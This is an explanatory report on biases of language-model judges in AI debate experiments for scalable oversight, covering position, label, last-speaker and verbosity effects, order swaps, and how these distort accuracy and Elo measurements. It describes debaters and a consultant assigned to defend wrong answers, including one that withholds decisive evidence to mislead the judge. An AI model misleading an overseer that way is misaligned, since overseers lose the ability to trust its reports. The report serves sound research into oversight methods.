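# Position, length and self-preference biases of model judges in AI debate experiments

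## Debate experiments with model judges, and how a biased judge distorts them

A debate experiment in AI safety research tests whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or another language model, knows too little to answer reliably alone, so it reads the transcript and picks an answer. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can compare how often the judge picks it with and without the debate. The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is that current training methods depend on someone telling good work from bad, but people cannot directly check the work of a system that knows more than they do.

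The idea of training AI through debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed having agents debate copies of themselves in short statements while a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The theoretical case rests on an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With optimal play, a debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In the paper's first experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a human, and it saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time alone and 88.9% of the time when two agents competed to convince it.

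Later experimenters mostly use language models as judges, largely because people are slow and expensive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explicitly used models as stand-ins for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

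Model judges do not always respond to debate as human judges do. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Without any manipulation of the judge's prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The result of a debate experiment with a model judge therefore depends partly on that judge, including any tendencies it has that are unrelated to the truth.

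### From question to verdict

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made their judges weaker by letting only the debaters read the source text, a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with four answers per question. The experimenters kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that annotators had rated the best distractor, and assigned one to each debater to defend.

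One of their published debates, from the trials with human judges, is about what a character called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie, and the two go on a hike. In answer A, which is correct, they look for uranium, find none and eat lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

In the opening round, Debater A quoted lines about the fruitless search and the sandwiches. Debater B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. Debater A then objected that this explanation takes place over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B answered with another passage in which Eddie explains physics. By the last round, Debater B had retreated to claiming that Teena learns from Eddie throughout the story, so the timing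 of one conversation hardly matters. The judge noticed that the isotope lesson took place at dinner and chose A with 85% confidence.

In each of the debate's three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds. The prompt asked for about 100 words per argument, and the experimenters rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's wording exactly. This check could not catch Debater B's mistake, because a genuine quotation can still come from the wrong scene. Some other experiments use sequential debate, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round. Carro and colleagues avoided that format because of earlier evidence that it biases the judge towards the second speaker.

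A model judge receives the question, the two answers labeled A and B, the transcript, and an instruction to trust only verified quotes. It reasons before giving its verdict as a single letter. In the transcripts that Khan and colleagues gave to model judges, Debater A always defends answer A and always speaks first, so a bias toward the letter A would produce the same verdicts as a bias toward the first speaker.

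### Consultancy and the judge alone

Consultancy removes one of the debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a version that Michael and colleagues set up in 2023, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge does not know whether the assigned answer is correct. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, the judge questions the consultant between rounds. A consultant may write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so the judge reads up to 900 words of argument in total under either protocol.

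A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it. In one transcript, the question is why nobody in a town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. In the story, he is a visitor from another star system, as revealed by a line about centuries of travel from a home near Canopus. The consultant, who had to argue that Gorka was using a false name, never quoted that line. The judge asked twice about other explanations, without success, and leaned towards the wrong answer with 55% confidence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that human judges got wrong and found that in 74% of them the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to bring up that evidence.

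The other comparison is a judge that sees the question and the two answers but no arguments. Its score shows how much the judge already knew or could guess, including any answers it may have seen in training. Khan and colleagues also tested a judge with access to the whole story, which gives a rough upper limit on the score. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and arranged for about half the judges to start from a mistaken general belief.

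Whether debate beats consultancy is a separate question from whether it beats the judge alone. Consultancy is hard for the judge, which makes it easy for debate to improve on, and not everyone accepts it as a benchmark. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2025 critique that instead proposes measuring how strongly a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception.

### Accuracy, win rate and Elo

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues average the accuracy with a correct consultant and the accuracy with an incorrect one. Judge accuracy is the evidence for the claim that debate helps a judge find the truth, and computing it requires an answer key.

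Win rate needs no answer key. It is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, right or wrong. When a debater $D_1$ meets an opponent $D_2$ on $N$ questions, the win rate of $D_1$ is

$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_N}{N}$$

where $w_i$ equals 1 when the judge picks $D_1$'s answer to question $i$ and 0 otherwise. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the experimenters make the debaters trade answers, run the match again and average the two results into $\bar{\omega}_1$.

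With many debaters it is convenient to turn win rates into a single rating for each. The Elo system, which comes from chess, assigns ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ such that

$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time, and a debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent is expected to win 64%. Khan and colleagues fit the ratings by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates, with Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. Their most persuasive version of GPT-4-Turbo in the human trials was rated 141 across all model judges, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 69% against Claude 2.1.

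Claims about persuasiveness are based on win rate and Elo. A high rating means that a judge, or a set of judges, tends to side with a debater, even if the debater is winning by being long-winded. With an answer key, experimenters can also give each debater two ratings, one for the debates in which it defends the correct answer and one for the others. The difference between the two ratings measures how much easier it is to win with the truth. Testing the claim that more persuasive debaters produce more accurate judges requires measuring both Elo and judge accuracy.

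Accuracy also has a weakness as a target, because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would score 100% and the experiment would not test the judge's ability. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning debaters for Elo, since conceding lowers a debater's rating.

Win rate and accuracy also come from different matches. In cross-play, different debaters compete, and the results show which one the judge prefers. Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, built from four language models with various methods of selecting or refining arguments, in a tournament of 40 matches. In self-play, two copies of one debater take opposite sides. Each copy wins half the time when averaged over both assignments, so win rate is uninformative, but accuracy is easiest to interpret because neither side is more skilled.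 Self-play also removes one possible bias, since a judge that favours text from its own model family has no reason to prefer either copy. In cross-play, that bias can raise one debater's rating.

### Three biases from the study of chatbots

The biases got their usual names in research on model judges in general. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace people in rating chatbot answers. The judge saw a question with two answers and declared one better or called a tie. The substitution mostly worked. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons in their benchmark, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But they also found position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias, which this report calls self-preference.

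To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of their 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and had each judge compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard. Even people could not always tell the answers apart, and position affects a judge's verdict more when neither answer is clearly better. When the assistants' names were swapped, Claude-v1's rate of favouring the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, so much of its apparent position bias was a bias towards the name "Assistant A".

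"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested verbosity bias on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding any information, and the rephrased list was placed before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%. All the judges could recognise two identical answers as a tie, so the failure was specific to the padding.

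The evidence on self-preference was much weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias existed, because their data were limited and the differences were small. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they considered difficult. Later papers often cite them for self-preference without mentioning this uncertainty.

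These judges are now several generations old, so their percentages are out of date, but the biases have persisted. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges from two model families, including open models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and found that stronger judges show less position and verbosity bias but still show some. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats all three of the 2023 biases as relevant to debate transcripts, and Khan and colleagues had already measured position and verbosity bias in their own debate judges. However, the size of a bias may differ between chatbot comparisons and debates. Chatbot answers don't reply to each other, and often neither is simply correct, whereas in a debate one side is right and the other can be shown to be wrong.

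### How a bias changes the result

A judge that ignores the transcript and always picks A scores 100% if the experimenters put every correct answer at A, 0% if they put every correct answer at B, and 50% if they split them evenly. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without training as a chat assistant, did choose A every time when Khan and colleagues tried to read confidence levels from it.

When an answer's position is fixed at A, the debater defending it wins every debate before such a judge, then loses every debate once the two debaters trade answers. Every debater averages a 50% win rate, and all have the same Elo rating. An experimenter could find perfect accuracy but no difference in persuasiveness between the best and worst debaters, which should arouse suspicion.

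Real judges mostly fall somewhere between this one and an unbiased one. Suppose a judge decides by position on a share $b$ of the questions and judges properly, with accuracy $p$, on the rest. Suppose also that the correct answer stands in the favoured position on a share $q$ of the questions where position decides. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-b)\,p + b\,q$$

This is a simplification, because a judge is more likely to choose by position when the arguments leave it uncertain, but it shows how the placement of the answers can affect the result.

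| Correct answers placed at A | Always picks A | Picks A by position on 30% of questions, otherwise 80% accurate | Unbiased, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Half | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 56% | 80% |

In the middle row, the bias only adds errors, which pull accuracy towards 50% and shrink the differences between protocols. If an unbiased judge would score 80% with debate and 60% alone, a judge that decides by position on 30% of questions in both conditions would score 71% and 57%, reducing the measured gain from 20 points to 14. In a small experiment, noise can hide the smaller gain, so debate may have helped on the questions where the judge read it even if the experiment found no benefit.

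In the other two rows, the bias favors either the correct side or the wrong one, so it raises or lowers accuracy by an amount unrelated to the arguments. Experimenters can prevent this for position bias by putting the correct answer in each position equally often, or by judging each debate in both orders. Random placement balances the positions only on average. With 47 questions, the size of one test set that Khan and colleagues used, a judge that always picks A would typically score about 7 points above or below 50% by chance. Length bias has no such simple remedy, because the debaters determine which side writes more. If the truthful debater has more evidence to quote and so tends to write longer arguments, a judge that just picks the longer argument will appear to be good at evaluating arguments.

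A bias can also affect one protocol more than the other and so change the gap between them. Speaking order matters in debate but not in consultancy, which has no opposing speaker. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about Covid and climate, found that GPT-4o as a judge was more robust with debate than with consultancy but sensitive to which debater spoke first. A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, was less sensitive to the order. Errors of this kind lower the debate score and leave the consultancy score largely unchanged, so they make debate look worse than it is.

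Deference to the speaker has the opposite effect. A judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%, since the consultant is wrong half the time. In a debate, deference cannot settle the question, because the judge hears two speakers who disagree. Suppose a judge is 70% accurate when it weighs the arguments, but defers to the consultant on 40% of questions. It would score 70% with debate and 62% with consultancy. This judge does do better with debate, but the 8-point gap does not show that the debate gave it anything it could not have worked out alone. Only a comparison with the judge answering alone can show that. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's answer at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate did better on reading-comprehension tasks where the debaters had a text the judge could not see, and gave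 mixed results on tasks without that advantage.

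## Judges that favour the first or last speaker, or an answer label

A judge that picks A far more often than B may favour the option that comes first in its prompt, the letter A itself, or whoever spoke first or last in the debate. Researchers often call all of these position bias, but an experimenter who removes one can leave the others in place.

A judge might read a transcript in which Pro speaks first and Con speaks last, followed by an instruction to answer A if Pro won and B if Con won. An experimenter can test the effect of place in the prompt by mentioning B before A in the instruction and changing nothing else. They can test the effect of the label by calling Pro "B" and Con "A" throughout. The arguments stay the same word for word in both tests, so an unbiased judge would still pick the same winner.

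The effect of having the last word is harder to test because a closing speech usually answers earlier ones, so moving it to the front would put the reply before the argument it answers. If both debaters wrote at the same time, the experimenter can show each round's arguments in either order. Otherwise, the experimenter can rerun the debate with the other side opening, although this will also change the arguments. The experimenter can also collect many finished debates and compare those that Pro ended with those that Con ended.

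The debater who speaks last has two advantages, because the judge has read that speech most recently and the opponent could not answer it. Only the first advantage points to a fault in the judge, since even a careful judge may find an unanswered argument more convincing. Simultaneous debate removes the second advantage, because neither debater sees the other's final argument before writing its own.

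In all these tests, some verdicts will change by chance, because a model that samples its answers can judge the same transcript differently the second time. Chance should move about as many verdicts one way as the other, so the evidence for a bias is a lopsided split among the changed verdicts. The total number of changes means little without knowing how many would have happened by chance.

### The order of the options

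Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested for all three effects on one set of debates. The debates came from debate.org, where two people argue Pro and Con, each posting one text per round, and visitors vote on who argued more convincingly. The researchers kept only debates that ran three to five rounds, had no forfeits, and had a winning margin of more than two votes. The debates in the dataset average about 1,575 words.

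These debates have no answer key, so a judge is scored on how often it agrees with the voters, who often sided with the last speaker. Con closed about 78% of the debates and won between 55% and 63% of them, depending on the number of rounds. Always naming the last speaker as the winner matches the voters' verdict 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than LLaMA2-70B did as a judge. A judge biased towards the last speaker would therefore look competent on this data.

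Liu and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 1,300 debates in which each side spoke last in half the debates and won half of those. The judges were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023. The prompt gave each speech under its speaker's label, then asked for only the winner's label, so the judges could not reason before answering, unlike the judges in most AI debate experiments.

In the first test nothing in the transcript moved. In one run the closing instruction always named Pro's label first, and in the other the order was random. Liu and colleagues compared the runs with McNemar's test, which ignores every debate whose verdict stayed the same. If $b$ verdicts moved one way and $c$ the other, the statistic is

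$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the changes were random. With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 switched from Pro to Con on 86 debates when the instruction always named Pro first, and from Con to Pro on 25. That gives a $\chi^2$ of 33.5. GPT-4 switched on 54 and 6, with a $\chi^2$ of 36.8 after a small correction. Both judges favoured the option that the instruction named second, and they did so with all four sets of labels that the researchers tried.

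These effects are clear but modest. The net shift towards Con was 61 of 1,300 debates for GPT-3.5, or about 5 percentage points, and 48 debates for GPT-4, or about 4 points. Half the debates in the random run already had Pro first, so a full reversal of the order would probably shift about twice as many. With the labels P and C, however, GPT-3.5 shifted by 189 debates, or almost 15 points, so the size of the bias also depended on the choice of labels, which is unrelated to the order.

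The direction of the bias also varies between studies. In the chatbot comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, most inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Liu and colleagues note that their result for GPT-4 contradicts an earlier finding that it prefers the first position. Experimenters therefore have to measure a judge's bias with the prompt they will use in the experiment, rather than rely on published results to correct for it.

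### The name of a side

In the second test, the researchers swapped the labels of the two sides and kept the option order random. A judge that follows the arguments should then change its answer from A to B. The table shows the number of debates in which the judge chose the same label both times, and so picked a different side as the winner.

| Labels exchanged | GPT-3.5 repeated its label | $\chi^2$ | GPT-4 repeated its label | $\chi^2$ |
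|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A in 59, B in 178 | 59.8 | A in 4, B in 36 | 24.0 |
| P and C | P in 166, C in 99 | 16.9 | P in 6, C in 134 | 115.2 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 in 33, −1 in 556 | 464.4 | 1 in 11, −1 in 166 | 134.0 |
| Pro and Con | Pro in 147, Con in 298 | 51.2 | Pro in 6, Con in 581 | 561.3 |

GPT-3.5 answered "−1" both times in 556 debates, 43% of the sample. With A and B, the labels that most debate experiments use, GPT-4 gave the same label both times in only 40 debates, and it chose B in 36 of them.

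The largest number for GPT-4 is the hardest to interpret, because calling the Pro side "Con" makes the label contradict the speeches, which usually reveal the side their author is on. If GPT-4 judged that the opponents of the motion had won, it could answer "Con" in both runs and mean the same debaters each time. The count would then reflect confusion about the labels rather than a preference for the word "Con". Liu and colleagues raise this problem for GPT-3.5's results with the same labels.

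They also tried the letters M and N, which are neighbours in the alphabet like A and B but which people rarely use to rank or number things. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between them. This suggests that the bias comes from ordinary text, where A and B often imply a sequence.

Label choice also affected how often the judges agreed with the voters. On 1,500 debates with the original mix of winners, GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters 82.0% of the time with A and B and 72.1% with 1 and −1. For GPT-4, 1 and −1 were the best labels, at 86.2%, and Pro and Con the worst, at 79.7%. Choosing labels by testing GPT-3.5 would therefore have ruled out the best set for GPT-4. Two of the researchers also judged 75 debates and agreed with the voters on 77% and 79%. The paper concludes that the models exceed human performance, but its human baseline is two individual readers trying to match the majority of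 an audience.

Some imbalance remained after the researchers randomised both the labels and the option order. GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, perhaps from a tendency to agree with the motion, while GPT-4 leaned towards Con. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before giving the verdict, a common remedy for position bias. This moved its verdicts further towards Pro than shuffling the options had. Since the instruction named Con second, the explanation may have added a new bias that offset the old one. The researchers treat this as a pilot result.

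A later test of names used *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), a debate system built to detect fake news. Two teams of four GPT-4o debaters argue over whether a news item is real or fake, and the Affirmative team opens. After the closing statements, one judge writes a neutral summary. Five more judges then score the teams on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics, each dividing seven points between the two sides. The total of 35 is odd, so the teams cannot tie.

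The researchers replaced the team names "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic" on 100 fake and 100 real items. The verdict changed on five fake items and four real ones, or 4.5% overall. They take this as evidence that the system is robust to names. They are probably right, but the judges can still infer from the new names which team defends the claim, so the test covers only a change of wording. A test with arbitrary labels would show whether the judges favour a name as such.

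### Exchanging A and B in AI debates

Khan and colleagues swapped the two answers on their set of 47 questions. Debater A always came first, so the swap measures the combined effect of order and label. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither had the advantage of a reply that the other couldn't answer.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy changed most when the answers changed position, under every protocol. Khan and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot deliberate properly and resort to guessing. GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to position as the human judges, but less sensitive than they were when judges saw only the question and the two answers, with no arguments. This fits the idea that position matters most when the judge has little other information. A chart caption in the same paper draws a sharper contrast between people and models, describing position bias in people as minimal.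 With 47 questions, one changed verdict shifts accuracy by about 2 percentage points, so the data cannot reliably show small differences between GPT-4-Turbo and people.

If position acts only as a tie-breaker, a judge should be unsure whenever swapping the answers reverses its verdict. Khan and colleagues checked this with the log probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo assigned to the letters A and B, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. They converted these into a confidence level:

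$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}$$

They expected confidence to be near 50% on the questions where the verdict reversed, and on average it was lower there. But they also report that in 25% of cases the model reversed its decision while remaining more than 98% confident. It is unclear whether this means a quarter of the reversals or a quarter of all cases, though the first seems more likely.

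A judge can be almost certain of one answer, then almost certain of the opposite one after the two swap positions, so discarding uncertain verdicts would not remove such cases. The 98% figure also should not be taken at face value, because GPT-4-Turbo's confidence levels were generally too high. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Base to be better calibrated, but could not use it because it always chose A.

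### The last word

In the debates from debate.org, the side that spoke last had a clear advantage with both judges. The next table shows the share of debates that each judge awarded to Pro, calculated from the published counts. On the balanced sample, a judge that always agreed with the voters would award 50% of debates to Pro in every cell.

| Labels for Pro and Con | GPT-3.5, Pro last | GPT-3.5, Con last | GPT-4, Pro last | GPT-4, Con last |
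|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61% | 33% | 55% | 45% |
| P and C | 62% | 29% | 43% | 35% |
| 1 and −1 | 37% | 11% | 44% | 37% |
| Pro and Con | 65% | 37% | 31% | 25% |

Speaking last raised a side's win rate by 26 to 34 percentage points when GPT-3.5 judged, and by 6 to 10 points when GPT-4 judged. The same table shows that GPT-3.5 also preferred the label −1, strongly enough to outweigh its preference for the last speaker. It chose Pro in only 37% of the debates where Pro spoke last and had the label 1.

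Liu and colleagues used a chi-square test of association because they were comparing different debates rather than two verdicts on the same one. Every p-value for GPT-3.5 was below 0.001. GPT-4's p-values for the first three label sets were below 0.001, 0.006 and 0.007. The printed value for the fourth is 0.001, but the counts imply about 0.01, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. For GPT-4 they also report the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It ranged from 0.069 to 0.099, compared with about 0.27 when calculated from the counts for GPT-3.5 with the labels A and B.

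Because the sample balanced the winners, the judges' preference for the last speaker goes beyond any that the voters had. But debates in which Pro speaks last are unusual on the site and may differ in subject or quality, which could have contributed to the result. GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker, the second-named option and the labels B and −1 on a separate dataset of live debates, whose transcripts average more than 17,000 words. The balanced sample included only 52 of these debates, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

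In a sequential AI debate, the second speaker has the last word in every round. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) tested both sequential and simultaneous debate with the same debaters and judge. The debaters (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) argued over 145 questions without correct answers, mostly moral dilemmas, in three turns of about 200 words each. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

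Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and each model spoke first in half of them. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates and would rarely win more than about 162. In five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance. The researchers conclude that sequential debate creates a systematic bias towards the second speaker.

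The design leaves another explanation open. Before each sequential debate, the opening model chose which side to defend, and the second speaker received the other. The opener's prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own beliefs, which the researchers had measured beforehand. The real judge had no such outlook and was told only to be objective. Openers often switched sides to suit the described judge, and so defended a view they had previously rejected.

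If Claude 3.5 Haiku's own views resembled the debaters', the second speaker would often win because it had the side the judge already preferred. The judge seems to have decided largely by side. Across the 12 sequential debates on a question, it picked the same side 85.9% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. Letting each model open half the debates balances the sides between models but not between speaking positions, because the opener always has the chosen side. Assigning the sides at random would separate the effect of speaking order from the judge's preference for a side.

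The simultaneous debates do not resolve this, because the judge saw each debate with the arguments in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. They published no separate figure for the effect of order in that format, so it cannot be compared with the second speaker's advantage in sequential debate. The debaters' Elo ratings can be compared across the two formats. O3 was well ahead in both, at 108 in sequential debate and 111 in simultaneous debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to zero. GPT-4o rose from −60 to −35, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from −54 to −88, and the two exchanged third and fourth place. The format therefore affected the ranking of similarly rated debaters, but not which debater came first.

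Han and colleagues found a much smaller effect of speaking order in their fake-news debates. When the Negative team opened instead of the Affirmative, the verdict changed on 7 of the 100 fake items and 5 of the 100 real ones. In all 12 cases the score moved by no more than 5 of the 35 points.

They do not report which team gained from the change, or how many verdicts would have changed if they had rerun the debates in the original order. The debaters wrote with a fair amount of randomness (temperature 0.7), so some of the 12 changes are probably due to chance. Even if every change had favoured the same team, the shift in this sample would be only 6 percentage points. The judging procedure may have reduced the effect of speaking order, because a summary of the whole debate followed the closing statements and several judges scored separate qualities. A single judge that reads the transcript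 and names a winner lacks these safeguards.

### Judges from 2025

The strongest evidence that newer models no longer have position bias comes from short answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias in model judges, including swapping the order of the answers and requiring step-by-step reasoning. The five judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The study appeared in April 2026, but the experiments ran between April and June 2025.

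To measure position bias, Soumik gave each judge 50 pairs of identical answers, on subjects from mathematics to creative writing. The judge could choose A, B or a tie. The bias score was the share of pairs on which the judge chose A minus the share on which it chose B:

$$b_{\text{pos}} = P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B})$$

A score of 1 means that the judge always chose the first answer, and −1 that it always chose the second. All five scores were 0.04 or lower. With 50 pairs, a score of 0.04 means that the judge chose the first answer two more times than the second. Soumik calls position bias negligible in these models, and found a much stronger preference for answers with headings, lists and other formatting.

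The test is easy to pass, though, because a judge only has to notice that the two texts are the same and call a tie. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested could do this, despite their strong position biases on answers that differed slightly. A judge that shows no bias on this test may therefore still have a large bias on close but different answers.

Soumik found further evidence of this in 400 pairs of real chatbot answers. He had each judge read both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. This raised ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, from 4% to 17% for Llama 3.3-70B and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the extra ties came from verdicts that changed with the order, though a few may have changed by chance. To explain them, he distinguishes position bias, a preference for one position, from position sensitivity, a tendency to reverse verdicts when the order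 changes.

If a judge's reversals favour the first position as often as the second, always putting the correct answer at A in a debate experiment will not inflate accuracy much. The judge is still unreliable on those questions, though, and its errors can hide a real difference between protocols. A low bias score therefore removes one concern about a debate result, but it does not show that the judge based its verdicts on the arguments.

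Pairs of short answers also leave out much of what happens in a debate. The two answers don't reply to each other, so neither has the last word. The judge reads a few hundred words or fewer, while debate transcripts are often much longer. GPT-4o can call a tie when it cannot decide between two chatbot answers, but a debate judge normally has to pick A or B. If it is unsure, the speaking order or answer label may determine its choice.

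Soumik's result is therefore good evidence that judges of that generation don't automatically choose the first slot. It is weak evidence about the effects of position and label in close debates, and no evidence about the effect of speaking last. Results conflict even on short comparisons. Soumik cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu, in which eight of nine judges always answered A on pairwise tasks.

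GPT-4o's results in debates also depend on the set-up. It was sensitive to which debater spoke first in debates about Covid and climate claims, but reversing the order in the fake-news debates changed at most 6% of verdicts. The fake-news system used six judges and a written summary, so a researcher with a single judge cannot assume that order will matter as little. The researcher could estimate the effects of labels and order directly by running that judge on a sample of the experiment's own transcripts and varying each separately.

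## Swapping the order: what it corrects and what it leaves

The usual remedy for position bias is an order swap. The judge reads each debate twice, with the sides exchanged the second time, and the experimenter combines the verdicts. A preference for the first position then helps the correct side in one reading and hurts it in the other. This makes the comparison fair, but it cannot recover the accuracy lost to the bias. The score also depends on how the experimenter counts debates with conflicting verdicts.

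### Judging one transcript twice

Khan and colleagues used the swap with their model judges. For a single question, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The experimenters assign the correct answer to one debater and the wrong answer to the other.
2. The debaters write their three simultaneous rounds. Each sees the earlier rounds with its own arguments listed first, so neither writes as the second speaker.
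3. The experimenters lay out the finished debate for the judge. Answer 1 becomes A, and its defender appears as Debater A and comes first in every round.
4. The judge picks A or B.
5. The experimenters make a second copy in which answer 2 becomes A. Its defender now has the name Debater A and comes first in every round. The rounds stay in order and the arguments keep their wording.
6. The judge reads the second copy and picks again. The experimenters translate both letters back into answers, so a consistent judge gives a different letter each time.

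The arguments have to make sense under either name. If Debater B writes "answer A is wrong", it will be attacking its own answer after the swap, whereas "my opponent is wrong" works in both orders. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the letters out of the debaters' prompts, and can search the finished transcripts for any that appear anyway.

Swapping the order takes more care when the judge asks questions between rounds, because the questions become part of the transcript. The experimenter has to redirect a question for Debater A to Debater B in the swapped copy. Human judges also sometimes wrote that they were leaning towards A, and such a remark would point to the wrong answer after the swap unless the experimenter changed it too.

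A fair comparison of two debaters needs both the order swap and a second debate on each question in which the debaters trade answers, which corrects for some answers being easier to defend. On the 291 questions that Khan and colleagues used for their tournament, one match therefore takes 582 debates, each judged in both orders, for a total of 1,164 verdicts.

Extra verdicts take little compute compared with extra debates. Relabelling a debate and judging it again takes one more call to the judge. The strongest debaters used best-of-16 sampling, in which a scoring model picks the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. To get enough candidates of the right length, the program generated 48 for each argument, or 288 for a three-round debate.

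### Why a sequential debate needs a second run

Relabelling the debaters in a finished transcript is not enough for a sequential debate. It would put replies before the arguments they answer, and the debater who had seen more of the debate when writing would keep that advantage in both versions of the transcript.

Running the debate again with the other side opening gives each side the advantage once, so averaging the two results treats them equally. But because the arguments are new, a changed verdict no longer shows that the judge was inconsistent. The debater that lost the first time may have found a better quotation. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would need to run several debates in each order and see how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same.

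### Accuracy that the swap does not restore

A small model shows what averaging can and cannot do. Let $d$ be the strength of the evidence for the truth and $b$ the strength of the position bias, both in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to about 73% and 2 to about 88%. The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability:

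$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The judge's accuracy is $s(d+b)$ when the truth is in the favoured place and $s(d-b)$ when it is in the other place. After an order swap, the average accuracy is

$$\frac{s(d+b)+s(d-b)}{2}$$

The table shows the results for moderately strong evidence, with $d = 1$.

| Position bias $b$ | Truth in the favoured place | Truth in the other place | Average after swapping |
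|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% |

An experimenter who always put the correct answer in the favoured position would report 95.3% accuracy for the most biased judge. Swapping the order lowers this to 61.1%, which removes the unfair advantage. But an unbiased judge with the same evidence would score 73.1%, and swapping does not recover the 12-point difference.

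With $b = 1$, the bias adds 15 points when the truth is in the favoured position and takes away 23 when it is not, which leaves a net loss. The gain is smaller because a judge that already leans towards the right answer has less room to improve than to get worse.

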